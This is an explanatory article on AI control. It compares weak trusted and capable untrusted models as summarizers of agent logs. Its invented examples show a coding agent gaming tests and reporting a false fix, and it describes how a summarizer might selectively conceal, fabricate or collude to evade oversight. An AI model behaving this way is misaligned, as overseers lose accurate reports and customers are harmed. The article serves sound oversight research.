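# Trusted and untrusted AI models as summarizers of another AI's logs

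## What does a summarizer do, and what makes one trusted?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It reads its instructions, runs commands, reads the results and picks the next step. Each run leaves a log, which is the full record of the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results. The overseer is the person or team who must decide from the log whether the work is good and whether the agent behaved properly.

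Few overseers can still read an agent's full logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. So overseers give the log to a second model, the summarizer, which condenses it or answers questions about it. They can choose a fairly weak model that they have reason to think would not deceive them, or a more capable one that will probably understand more of what the agent did but might also help hide it.

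### One log, seen three ways

Take an invented case. A company asks a coding agent to repair the refund code of its web shop. The log has 140 entries, and six of them tell the story:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Make the refund tests pass. Do not change the tests. |
| 38 | Tool result | 63 of 64 tests pass. Refunds in yen come out 100 times too small. |
| 131 | Reasoning | Every repair so far breaks something else. The code could check whether a test is running and return the expected amount. |
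| 132 | Tool call | Edits the refund file so that it does exactly that. |
| 133 | Tool result | 64 of 64 tests pass. |
| 140 | Final message | The refund bug is fixed and all tests pass. |

Entry 131 is part of the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. In entry 132, the agent cheats by editing the code to recognise a test and give the right answer only then. The bug remains, so customers in Japan still get back only a hundredth of their money. An overseer with the full log will find this if they read as far as entry 131 and know enough programming to understand the edit.

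A monitor is a model that scores or flags behaviour without describing it, so it gives the overseer much less to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines one common type as an automated system that reads an agent's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. Somebody can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. For the refund log, a monitor might return 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps with a pointer to entry 132. The overseer would then know that the log is worth opening, but not yet what happened.

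A summarizer returns an account in prose. It might write this:

> The agent traced the failure to refunds in yen and tried several repairs. It then made the code return the expected amount whenever a test is running. All 64 tests pass, but the bug remains for customers.

Or it might write this:

> The agent traced the failure to refunds in yen, tried several repairs and edited the refund file. All 64 tests now pass.

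The shorter version is entirely true, reads well, and answers the overseer's question, but it gives no sign that anything was left out. The overseer could notice the omission only if they already knew about entry 132, in which case they wouldn't need the summary.

A monitor can fail silently too, of course. If it returns 0.04 for the refund log, the overseer moves on and the bug goes to customers. The summary is still the more dangerous of the two to get wrong, because of what the reader believes afterwards. Someone who sees 0.04 knows that they have read nothing about the run. Someone who reads a fluent paragraph thinks they know what happened, and has lost the main reason to go and look. It's also harder to find out how often a summarizer fails. A developer can run a monitor over a thousand logs with known answers and count the misses; to do the same with summaries, somebody must first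 settle what each summary ought to have contained. (If nobody ever opens a low-scoring log or tests the monitor, much of this advantage disappears.)

False alarms are a smaller worry because anyone who checks them will find that they are wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that flags faulty steps in a model's reasoning. On two of the thirteen test cases, it caught every faulty step, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct. Checking the false flags wastes an overseer's time but doesn't leave them with a false picture of what the model did.

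### Trust concerns intent

A summarizer might leave out entry 132 because it did not understand what the edit does, because it understood the edit but considered it a minor detail, or because it understood the edit's importance and left it out to protect the agent. The overseer reads the same two sentences in all three cases. The terms "trusted" and "untrusted" concern only the third case, deliberate omission.

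A trusted model is one that its overseers judge unable, or very unlikely, to deceive them on purpose. An untrusted model is one for which nobody can rule out deliberate deception. A trusted model can still be bad at the job. If it cannot follow the refund code, it will miss the cheat unintentionally, and the company will still ship the bug. Both terms come from research on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model safely even if that model is working against its operators.

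A model is untrusted if it is capable enough to deceive well and no one has good evidence that it wouldn't. It may still have an excellent reputation and never deceive anyone. Similarly, a bank that has two clerks count the cash together doesn't suspect either of them, but has decided not to depend on either one's honesty. The label describes what the overseer knows, so two overseers with different evidence can reasonably classify the same model differently.

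### Grounds for calling a model trusted

An overseer can judge whether to trust a model by its capabilities, its behavior in tests, or its record in use.

Inability looks like the strongest of these reasons for trust. To cover for the coding agent, a summarizer has to recognise that entry 132 is misconduct and then write an account that passes the overseer's checks. A developer can test this directly by ordering the model to hide the edit and seeing whether a careful reader catches it. If the model tries its best and still fails, it is unlikely to succeed unprompted.

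A summarizer can hide something by leaving out a sentence, which takes almost no skill, whereas planning a break-in takes many steps. It is therefore harder to show that a model is incapable of deception as a summarizer than in most other roles where deception would matter. The omission is also hard to catch by reading the summarizer's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues argue that a Transformer, the usual model design, must write out part of its reasoning when a task needs a long enough sequence of dependent steps, because the written text is its working memory. They add that this protection lapses for tasks that need little reasoning, because the model can do the incriminating part internally, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. Dropping one line from a summary seems to be such a task.

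The overseer can also test a model by giving it logs with known misconduct and seeing what it reports. A good result is evidence for trusting the model, but weaker evidence than it first seems, because models sometimes recognise a test and, as Korbak and colleagues note, this can change how they behave. Outsiders usually have few test results to look at. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products from public information. For 25 of them the developers disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 there is no information about third-party testing. These figures are for whole products, and a summarizer needs only a model, but a company choosing among the models behind these products would have similarly little information.

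*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the features that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer for overseeing models in use, finds that when developers do publish test results, readers have only the developer's word for their integrity. None of the vendors with an evaluation service signs its results in a way that lets others verify them.

A summarizer's record of use is evidence of honesty only if people have checked its summaries against the logs. Suppose a model has written 100,000 summaries and nobody has caught it hiding anything. If people compared a few thousand of those summaries with the logs, the record is good evidence of honesty, at least for ordinary logs where little was at stake. Without any such comparisons, it shows only that the summaries read well.

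An overseer can't establish trust just by choosing a small or old model, because size and age are only rough signs of inability. "Small" usually refers to price and speed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 reasoning model, to customers who want lower cost and latency. A recent small model may well outdo a large one from a few years earlier, and a developer can still train a small model that lies, on purpose or by accident. An older model has had more time to build up a record, but somebody still has to have checked its work. Its abilities can also grow after release. Ansari describes how capability now increases after training, as users give a model more computation per question or put it in a loop with tools and memory. If an overseer judged a model harmless as a chatbot in 2024, that judgment doesn't cover the same model with a search tool, stored notes and an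 hour to think.

### When the provider has already chosen

Overseers often can't choose who summarizes an agent's reasoning, because many companies build agents on a model they rent through an API, the interface by which one firm's software calls another's. The provider holds the raw chain of thought and decides what to pass on. Ansari compared what the main providers pass on, using documentation from 22 May 2026, and *When the Chain Breaks* gives a similar overview as of March. Neither fully matches what the providers publish in *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Anthropic's *Thinking*.

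| Provider | Ansari | *When the Chain Breaks* | Provider's own documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary only | Summary | Summary on request, no raw reasoning |
| Google | Full reasoning in the web console, only an encrypted signature by API | Summary | Summary on request by API |
| Anthropic | Raw, summarized or omitted, at the caller's choice | Raw by API, summary in the app | Summary or empty text, no raw reasoning |

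The entries for Anthropic matter most because both surveys present it as the only one of the three providers that returns raw reasoning through its API. Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, but Ansari lists "enabled" as the setting that does. In Anthropic's documentation, "enabled" only turns thinking on in some older models, and a separate setting controls what the caller sees. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is a mix-up of these two settings. A policy change since the spring would not explain it, because in an older version of the documentation, Anthropic's *extended thinking*, Claude 4 models already return summaries and only the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returns its full thinking. Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no thinking text unless the customer requests the summary.

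Google's documentation is less clear. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes what users of the web console see as the "full thinking process" near the top and a "summarized thought process" further down. Customers using the API can get a summary, contrary to Ansari's entry. According to their own documentation, all three providers have made roughly the same choice, which is to give outsiders a summary written by a model, or nothing. Ansari saw three distinct choices, with Anthropic choosing transparency.

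Providers give several reasons for hiding a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. When OpenAI first hid the reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, it did so partly for competitive advantage, which the developer Simon Willison took to mean keeping rivals from training on it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected that hiding key details of how a model handled his prompt "feels like a big step backwards". Hiding the reasoning could also help safety. Korbak and colleagues worry that if users could read it, developers would come under pressure to train it to look acceptable, which would make it less informative to monitors. They don't recommend for or against hiding it.

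In the refund log, the company still has the tool calls because its own systems carried them out, so anyone can read entry 132. But entry 131, where the agent explains what the edit is for, might reach the company only as a remark about weighing several approaches to currency conversion. OpenAI reports the exact number of hidden tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text. In its documentation's example, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 tokens are reasoning, so the customer knows that reasoning made up 86 percent of the output but can read at most a summary of it. Customers can't rely on asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse such requests.

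An overseer who then runs a summarizer over the log is partly summarizing another model's summary. This is deliberate in hierarchical summarization, where a model condenses pieces of a record and then condenses the results. Even if the overseer chose their own summarizer carefully, they know almost nothing about the earlier one. Anthropic identifies it only as a different model from the one the customer called. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, resells Claude, and its *Extended thinking* warns that the prompt given to the summarizer model may change. An outsider can hardly assess the ability, test results or record of an unnamed model whose instructions may change.

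Some agent products show even less. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 10 of the 30 products provide detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning, while 6 show summarized reasoning and no detailed record of tool use. An overseer using one of those 6 could not have found entry 132, even after becoming suspicious.

Buyers who insist on the raw reasoning can get it from some models. *When the Chain Breaks* lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as returning it by API. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with it in gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and run. Requiring raw reasoning narrows the choice of agent, however, and a company that wants a hosted OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model to do the work has to accept the provider's summarizer.

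## When would a capable untrusted summarizer catch more than a weak trusted one?

A weak summarizer might lose entry 132, the edit that cheats the refund tests, through misunderstanding, and a capable one through deliberate concealment. Three numbers decide which risk is larger:

- *w* is the chance that the weak model's summary keeps the decisive evidence, meaning whatever the overseer needs in order to recognise the misconduct.
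- *c* is the same chance for a capable model that is honest.
- *s* is the chance that the capable model deliberately conceals evidence it would otherwise have reported.

The weak model catches a share *w* of all misconduct. The capable model catches *c*(1 − *s*), because it has to notice the evidence and then also report it. The two are level when

*s* = 1 − *w*/*c*

and the capable model does better whenever *s* is lower than that. So the overseer doesn't have to believe that the capable model is honest. They only have to believe that it conceals less often than the break-even rate.

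### How much concealment an overseer can afford

The break-even rate depends heavily on the kind of misconduct. The numbers in the next two cases are illustrations, not measurements.

The first case is subtle sabotage, which is deliberate harm done through steps that each look like ordinary work. For example, the agent might weaken the refund code through five small edits, and a reader could see the problem only by understanding all five together. A weak model might keep the decisive evidence 60% of the time and an honest capable one 95% of the time. The break-even is 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 37%, so an untrusted capable model would catch more than the weak one if it covered up less than that share of the sabotage it noticed.

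Now suppose the agent deletes a failing test after being told not to change the tests. Almost any reader would recognise this, so *w* might be 0.93 and *c* 0.97. The break-even concealment rate falls to about 4%. If the capable model conceals one case in twenty, it misses about 78 cases in 1,000, against 70 for the weak model. Its extra ability gains so little here that there is little reason to risk relying on its honesty.

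The plain case is also more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the weak model's true rate is 0.96 rather than 0.93, the break-even drops from 4% to 1%. In the sabotage case, raising *w* from 0.60 to 0.70 still leaves a break-even of 26%. Experiments are needed to measure how often weaker models lose such evidence.

An overseer can test both models on planted cases, which are logs with known misconduct. The share that the capable model reports is *c*(1 − *s*), which already includes the effect of any concealment. If models behaved the same way in tests and in use, the overseer could pick whichever scored higher without using the formula or considering motives. But models sometimes recognise a test, so the overseer still has to estimate how much the capable one conceals when it doesn't suspect one.

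### Using both

Nothing stops an overseer from running both summarizers and opening the log if either one reports misconduct. The pair fails only when both summaries lack the evidence. If the two models' misses are independent, the chance of catching the misconduct is

1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*(1 − *s*)).

With the same illustrative numbers as before, this gives:

| How often the capable model conceals | Sabotage, capable model alone | Sabotage, both | Plain misconduct, capable model alone | Plain misconduct, both |
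|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 86% | 94% | 87% | 99% |
| 40% | 57% | 83% | 58% | 97% |
| Always | 0% | 60% | 0% | 93% |

The pair catches 98% of sabotage if the capable model is honest, but the weak summary adds only three points of that. The weak summary is mainly useful if the capable model is dishonest, because it keeps the pair's catch rate at 60% or higher even if the capable model hides everything.

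The 98% is probably too high, since it depends on the weak model catching 60% of the cases the capable one misses, and those are likely to be the hardest. If the weak model misses all of them too, the pair catches 95%, the same as the capable model alone. The pair would still protect almost as well against concealment: with 40% concealment, these shared blind spots reduce its catch rate from 83% to 81%, and its minimum catch rate stays at 60%.

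Shared blind spots are a much bigger problem for a pair of capable models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the mistakes AI judges made when picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time on the main test set. Their errors still had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two capable summarizers each missed 5% of cases and their errors had that correlation, both would miss about 29 cases in 1,000, compared with two or three if their errors were independent.

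Models' errors also overlap on other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' wrong answers may be defensible. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The overlap also seems to grow with ability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among more accurate models and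 among models that share a developer or base architecture.

This favours pairing a capable model with a weak one over pairing two capable ones. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). At that level, the pair in the sabotage case would catch about 97%. Some of this independence probably comes from guessing. The small models were right only 66% of the time on a task where a coin toss gets 50%, and errors from guessing aren't correlated with other models' errors.

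None of these experiments used summaries of logs, and summarizing may add another weakness that both kinds of model share. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what 13 models keep when they shorten a text. The models' priorities were broadly consistent across families and sizes, but only weakly matched people's sense of what matters. If a weak and a capable summarizer both treat the edit in entry 132 of 140 as a detail, both will leave it out, even though the capable one understood it.

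The pair also raises more false alarms, because either summary can send the overseer to the log. Suppose that ten of 10,000 logs contain subtle sabotage, and that the capable model wrongly reports misconduct in 2% of the clean logs and the weak model in 5%. The capable model alone produces about 200 false alarms, and adding the weak one produces about 490 more. The weak model also catches, on average, 0.3 more cases of sabotage if the capable model is honest, or 2.6 more if the capable model conceals 40% of what it finds. Whether the second summary is worth the overseer's time therefore depends on *s*, the number that the overseer knows least about.

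Doctors do the same calculation when they repeat a test and act on any positive result. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe a stool test for bowel cancer that caught nine of ten cancers. Two independent tests of that quality would catch 99%. In the patients' records, the second test was negative for the one cancer that the first had missed, and it added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to tell how much a second test usually adds. These patients also took the same test twice, so the closest parallel is running one summarizer twice on the same log, which is probably the least useful way to spend money on a second summary.

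### What a single rate of concealment hides

So far *s* has been a single number, as if the capable model concealed misconduct at random. A model that hides misconduct for a reason would presumably choose which cases to hide.

The capable model might conceal the most severe sabotage. Suppose that 100 logs contain sabotage, 90 of them minor and 10 severe, and that the capable model reports all the minor sabotage it notices but conceals 80% of the severe. Overall it conceals 8%, far below the break-even of 37%, so it is the better choice according to the formula. It catches about 85 minor cases and 2 severe ones, while the weak model catches 54 minor cases and 6 severe ones. The capable model catches more cases in total, but if a severe case does more than about eight times the harm of a minor one, the weak model prevents more harm.

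This pattern would fit what economists know about people, though real models may not follow it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists high stakes and clear mutual gains among the conditions that make collusion easier, along with repeated dealings between a small set of actors and weak outside monitoring. An overseer can allow for the danger by calculating the break-even separately for each level of severity, but the severe cases are the rarest, so they will have the least data.

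The capable model could also choose to conceal the sabotage that the weak one would miss. If it conceals 40% of the sabotage at random, the pair still catches 83%, but if it conceals exactly the 40% that the weak model would miss, the pair catches only 60%, the same as the weak model alone. To do this, the capable model would need to predict accurately what the weak one would miss, which a much more capable model may well be able to do.

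Averages can also mislead because every copy of a model has the same weights and so roughly the same dispositions. Suppose 1,000 logs contain subtle sabotage and an overseer puts *s* at 5%. This could mean that the model conceals about one case in twenty, so that it catches about 900. Or it could mean that the model is 95% likely to be honest throughout and 5% likely to conceal everything, so that it catches either 950 or none. The expected number is the same, but if the model conceals everything, every summary fails at once. The overseer would see 1,000 clean reports and probably take them as evidence that the agents behave well. A weak summarizer is useful here because it would still catch about 600.

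Consistent concealment should be easier to discover than occasional concealment, because a few spot checks on the right logs would expose it. It is no longer easier to discover if the model conceals only in response to a cue that the tests lack.

Weak trusted models repeat their failures across copies too. If a model can't follow currency code, it will miss the cheat in every refund log, and *w* = 0.60 may mean that it always catches some kinds of sabotage and never catches others. But a trusted model isn't trying to hide its weaknesses, so a developer can find them with ordinary tests and use something else for the kinds of sabotage it misses.

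### Concealing evidence and inventing it

In 1986 Jean Tirole published what became economists' standard model of dishonest go-betweens. A principal hires an agent to produce something and a supervisor to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how easy the job was and sometimes finds nothing. Anyone who sees the proof can verify it, so the supervisor can't forge it but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. An agent with an easy job earns more if the principal thinks it was hard, and will share the gain with a supervisor who hides the proof.

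The principal can respond by paying the supervisor at least as much for proof as the agent would pay for silence, or by changing the agent's contract so that silence is worth less. Both remedies cost money, but the principal still profits from employing the supervisor, as Baliga summarises the result in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*.

A summarizer that leaves out entry 132 is in much the same position as this supervisor. If the summary points to the entry, the overseer can open the log and verify it, as long as the summarizer can't alter the log, but the overseer has nothing to verify if the summary leaves the entry out.

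Tirole's remedy is harder to apply to summarizers. His supervisor colludes for a share of the agent's gain, so a large enough reward for honest reporting can outbid the agent. A summarizer isn't paid, and it might cover for an agent without receiving anything, for example because both are copies of one model with the same aims. Developers can reward honest reporting during training, but they then have to find out whether the model learned to report misconduct always or only when someone is likely to check.

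A summarizer can also invent things, which the 1986 supervisor cannot. It could write that the agent removed the test-detecting code in entry 136 when no such edit exists. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier version of the theory, models a production engineer who samples a worker's output and can forge evidence to understate the number of faulty pieces. If the engineer and the worker can make secret payments to each other, and the principal sees only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless and the principal wouldn't hire one.

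That result depends on the principal being able to observe almost nothing. Tirole points out that if the principal can also observe some outcome related to quality, they can tie the engineer's pay to it and make supervision useful again. Baliga shows that a supervisor can be worth employing even when nobody can verify the information and all three parties can collude.

An overseer is much better placed than the principal in the engineer example, because the log still exists. If every statement in a summary has to cite a log entry, anyone can expose the invented edit by opening entry 136, but an omission has no citation to check. In this respect, a summarizer that invents events may be less dangerous than one that omits them, as long as somebody checks the citations.

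The case for using both summarizers is weaker if the capable model invents explanations for the decisive evidence instead of just omitting it. The break-even formula is the same in both cases, because the overseer loses the evidence either way, but with two summaries an invented explanation can also discredit the other summary. Suppose the weak model correctly reports the cheat, and the capable model's summary mentions the same edit but adds that the agent later reversed it. An overseer who knows that the weak model often raises false alarms may believe the better-written account and not open the log. If the capable model always covers for the agent, and its explanations persuade the overseer to dismiss a quarter of the weak model's correct reports, the pair catches 45% of the sabotage, compared with 60% for the weak model alone. The 60% floor holds only if the overseer opens the log whenever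 either summary reports misconduct, however convincing the other summary is.

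## What does a weaker summarizer miss?

A capable summarizer is worth the risk that it will conceal something only if a weaker one would miss much of the evidence. The few experiments on this are mostly indirect. They suggest that weak models can describe individual steps of a run almost as well as strong ones, but miss more when the overseer has to connect several steps to understand what happened.

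### How a capability gap becomes an omission

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the model that produced a log and the model that summarizes it. Suppose a bakery asks an agent for a program that forecasts daily bread sales. The agent has to test the forecast on March, so it must not use March for training. The log has 400 entries, and six of them matter:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
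|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Build a sales forecast. Test it on March. Do not train it on March. |
| 23 | Tool call | Copies the sales table to a file called "history". |
| 61 | Tool call | Deletes March from the sales table. |
| 288 | Tool call | Trains the forecast on "history". |
| 289 | Tool result | Average error in March: 2%. |
| 400 | Final message | The forecast is off by 2% on average. |

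The agent deleted March from the table but then trained the forecast on an older copy that still contained it, so the 2% doesn't show how accurate the forecast will be in April. This may well be an honest mistake, but the bakery needs to know about it before ordering flour.

A poor summary might read:

> The agent deleted March from the sales table, trained the forecast and tested it on March. The average error was 2%.

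A good one might read:

> The agent reports an average error of 2% in March, but the test was not fair. The agent deleted March from the sales table (entry 61), then trained the forecast on an older copy that still included March (entries 23 and 288).

Every statement in the poor summary is true, and mentioning the deletion even makes the test sound careful.

A summarizer can write the good summary only if it sees why entry 288 matters. A forecasting model can do well on days it was trained on simply by repeating them, and a summarizer that doesn't know this will read the entry as routine. Even strong models can miss the point of a step if they lack context. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked through a project's history, where it could find the official fix for the fault it was supposed to repair. Opus called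 this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only when the researchers also gave it the report describing the fault.

The model then has to connect entry 288 with entry 23, 265 entries earlier, and notice that the deletion in entry 61 didn't touch the copy. In real logs, the evidence can be much further apart. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reading long logs, and its use on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. Sub-agents, which did tasks for the main agent, produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. A summarizer with only the main agent's log would see about a ninth of the run. That log would show what the main agent told the sub-agents to do, but as Pilditch and colleagues point out, this may differ from what the sub-agents did.

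Finally, the summarizer has to decide what to leave out. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on software logs, describes logs as noisy, dense in time and unevenly informative, which makes them harder to summarize than ordinary text. The bakery log might contain thirty copy commands, of which only entry 23 matters. A summarizer that doesn't understand that entry may well drop it with the rest.

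Small disadvantages at each of these three points compound. As an invented example, a weak model that gets each one right 85% of the time, independently, keeps the evidence in 61% of cases, while a capable model at 98% keeps it in 94%. Plain misconduct is easier to summarize because the summarizer doesn't have to connect separate pieces of evidence.

Splitting the log can cause the same omission even when the summarizer is capable. If one call to the model summarizes entries 1 to 100 and another summarizes entries 201 to 300, the first call includes the copy command in entry 23 but not the later entries that show the agent training on the copy. Without those later entries, even an expert would probably leave the command out. The model that combines the summaries can't recover it unless it can go back to the log.

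### Anthropic's two-stage summaries

Anthropic faced the problem of long records in October 2024, when it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer for a user. Some abuse of this feature is visible only across many interactions. A request to click a button, for example, might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that scores each interaction separately will struggle to tell these apart. It is also usually trained on a fixed list of harms, so it can miss new ones. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to supplement its classifiers.

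In the first stage, a model summarizes each interaction separately. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, which the model reduces to a few hundred tokens of text. Each summary follows a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used.

These summaries are short enough that hundreds fit in a single prompt. In the second stage, a model reads many of them together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions, so that a person can check the conclusions against the originals.

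The summarizer also sorts what it finds into tiers of harm, which determine what people review. Its instructions give examples for each tier and tell it to flag clearly harmful activity that the examples don't cover. According to Sumers and colleagues, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't among the examples. Reviewers then look at the flagged users, whom Anthropic can warn or ban.

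Anthropic's safeguards staff checked the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which came from real users and from internal testers who tried to misuse the system. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it captured everything important). Of the summaries written by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% were accurate enough for a decision about harm, meaning a rating of "Mostly" or better, and 98% were sufficiently complete.

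These are good results for finding misuse, but they can't show that the summaries would expose sabotage by the model. A user who misuses an agent generally has to tell it what to do, so the request is strong evidence, and the summarizer is instructed to report the user's intent. A sabotaging agent may have received an innocent request, in which case the only evidence would be in its own steps.

A summarizer can also have a high average score and still fail on all the cases that matter. If one interaction in a hundred contained subtle sabotage and the summarizer missed it every time, 99% of its summaries could still be complete. Raters might not mark down the other 1%, because they can only notice an omission if they recognise that the missing detail was important in the original. A rater who knows nothing about forecasting might well call the poor summary of the bakery log complete.

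An overseer can also learn little about weak summarizers from the ratings. Anthropic launched computer use with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the summarizer was about as capable as the agent.

Sumers and colleagues found the second stage harder to assess because its reports contain more inference. Reviewers read the report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The team concluded that the reports were highly reliable. This procedure is good at finding false accusations, but if a report made a harmful user look harmless, the reviewer had no reason to read the prompts. The team also measured how many harmful cases the system caught, but the people whose judgments it used as the standard had started from the same reports.

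### Who gains from a summary

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested Anthropic's two-stage method with monitors of different strength. Tian, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models harmful tasks to carry out on an isolated computer and had other models monitor the runs. On average, the monitors caught 77% of the harmful tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet did modestly better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

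Both monitors then summarized the individual steps and combined the summaries into a report before judging. This raised detection by up to 13%. On runs by a Claude 4 Sonnet agent, the Claude 4 Sonnet monitor gained more than the weaker Claude 3.7 monitor, so summarizing widened the difference between them. If this holds generally, a weak model loses more than a strong one when given the same instruction to condense a log.

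Two monitors and one agent are limited evidence for that conclusion. The measure also counts only harmful tasks caught, so a monitor could improve its score by flagging more tasks, harmful or not. Most of the runs took no more than ten steps, whereas overseers mainly need summaries for runs of hundreds or thousands. And because the harm was in the user's request, the experiment is limited as evidence about sabotage in the same way as Anthropic's ratings.

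### A cheap model reads, a capable one concludes

Having a capable model read every page is expensive, so developers may give most of the reading to a cheaper one. Yan, Yu and colleagues did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to study how a model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Each game left a log of about 50,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers chose for its balance of cost and performance, summarized each log in about 10,000 tokens. It then condensed the 36 summaries from each training batch into a single summary of about 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses, such as that the model became more deceptive as training went on.

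By the time Opus was used, Flash had reduced 1.8 million tokens of games to 10,000. Opus was more capable, but it could reason only about what Flash had kept, so it could not recover anything Flash had failed to understand.

Three developers of the training environment rated the 14 hypotheses from the summaries and gave them an average helpfulness score of 0.90 out of 1. The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses were useful by showing AI judges two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came first. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses made the judges significantly more accurate. In a similar test with 32 volunteers, one of six hypotheses raised accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the other five lowered it by 15 to 48 points.

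This was a hard test for the summaries. The passages were only 250 tokens long and, as Yan and colleagues note, a claim about growing deception may need a whole game to confirm. The volunteers also saw only five pairs of passages for each hypothesis. But the gap between the experts' approval and the practical results suggests that an overseer who judges summaries by how insightful they seem could be misled.

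The researchers also analysed the raw logs with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. These features picked up local habits that were "largely invisible to the summarizer", such as posing as an emperor, issuing ultimatums and correcting mistakes mid-thought. They also helped the team find a habit that resembled a bug. The model earned a small reward for each message it sent, so it learned to send duplicates, and it began writing duplicate diary entries too, even though these earned no reward. The summaries were better at capturing broad developments, such as the growing hostility towards Germany.

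A more capable summarizer might have kept more of the local habits, but Yan and colleagues didn't test one in place of Flash. They attribute the difference mainly to method, since the summaries covered whole games while the features came only from the model's own turns. They also tested whether the hypotheses were useful but didn't measure how much the summaries left out.

### Weak and strong summarizers on the same material

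No known published experiment gives whole logs to both a weak and a strong summarizer and then measures what an overseer misses. Two experiments come close, but they suggest different answers.

The tool in *Hodoscope* helps people find misconduct that nobody thought to look for. A model writes a short description of every action an agent took, without details specific to the task. The tool then groups similar descriptions and highlights actions that are unusually common in one model or one kind of task. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to open before reaching the first confirmed case of misconduct. They ran the test on three sets of coding tasks, first with descriptions by GPT-5.2 and then by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini:

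| Descriptions by | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody (raw actions) | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Nobody (random order) | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The weaker model did about as well as the stronger one, but the researchers also changed the model that compares the descriptions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a weaker summarizer. The task also lacked most of what makes summarizing a log difficult. The model described one action at a time, so it didn't have to connect actions or choose which to mention. The misconduct consisted of clear-cut acts such as changing a test file. Reviewers could also open the original action, and a poor description of one action did little harm as long as similar actions were grouped together.

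*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) tested summaries that had to cover more. An agent on a long task can run out of room for its history, so a model condenses it and the agent continues from the summary. The agent is more likely to fail if the summary has lost something it needs, so its success rate gives an objective measure of the damage. On 25 software repair tasks, a Qwen agent solved 53.3% when it wrote its own summaries. It solved 37.3% with summaries by Qwen3.5-9B and 28.0% with summaries by Gemma-4-12B, both smaller models.

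The loss was much smaller with a different method of compressing the history. The agent solved 68.0% of tasks with its own summaries, and 62.7% and 66.7% with summaries from the two smaller models. The loss from using a weaker summarizer therefore depends heavily on what it has to condense and how.

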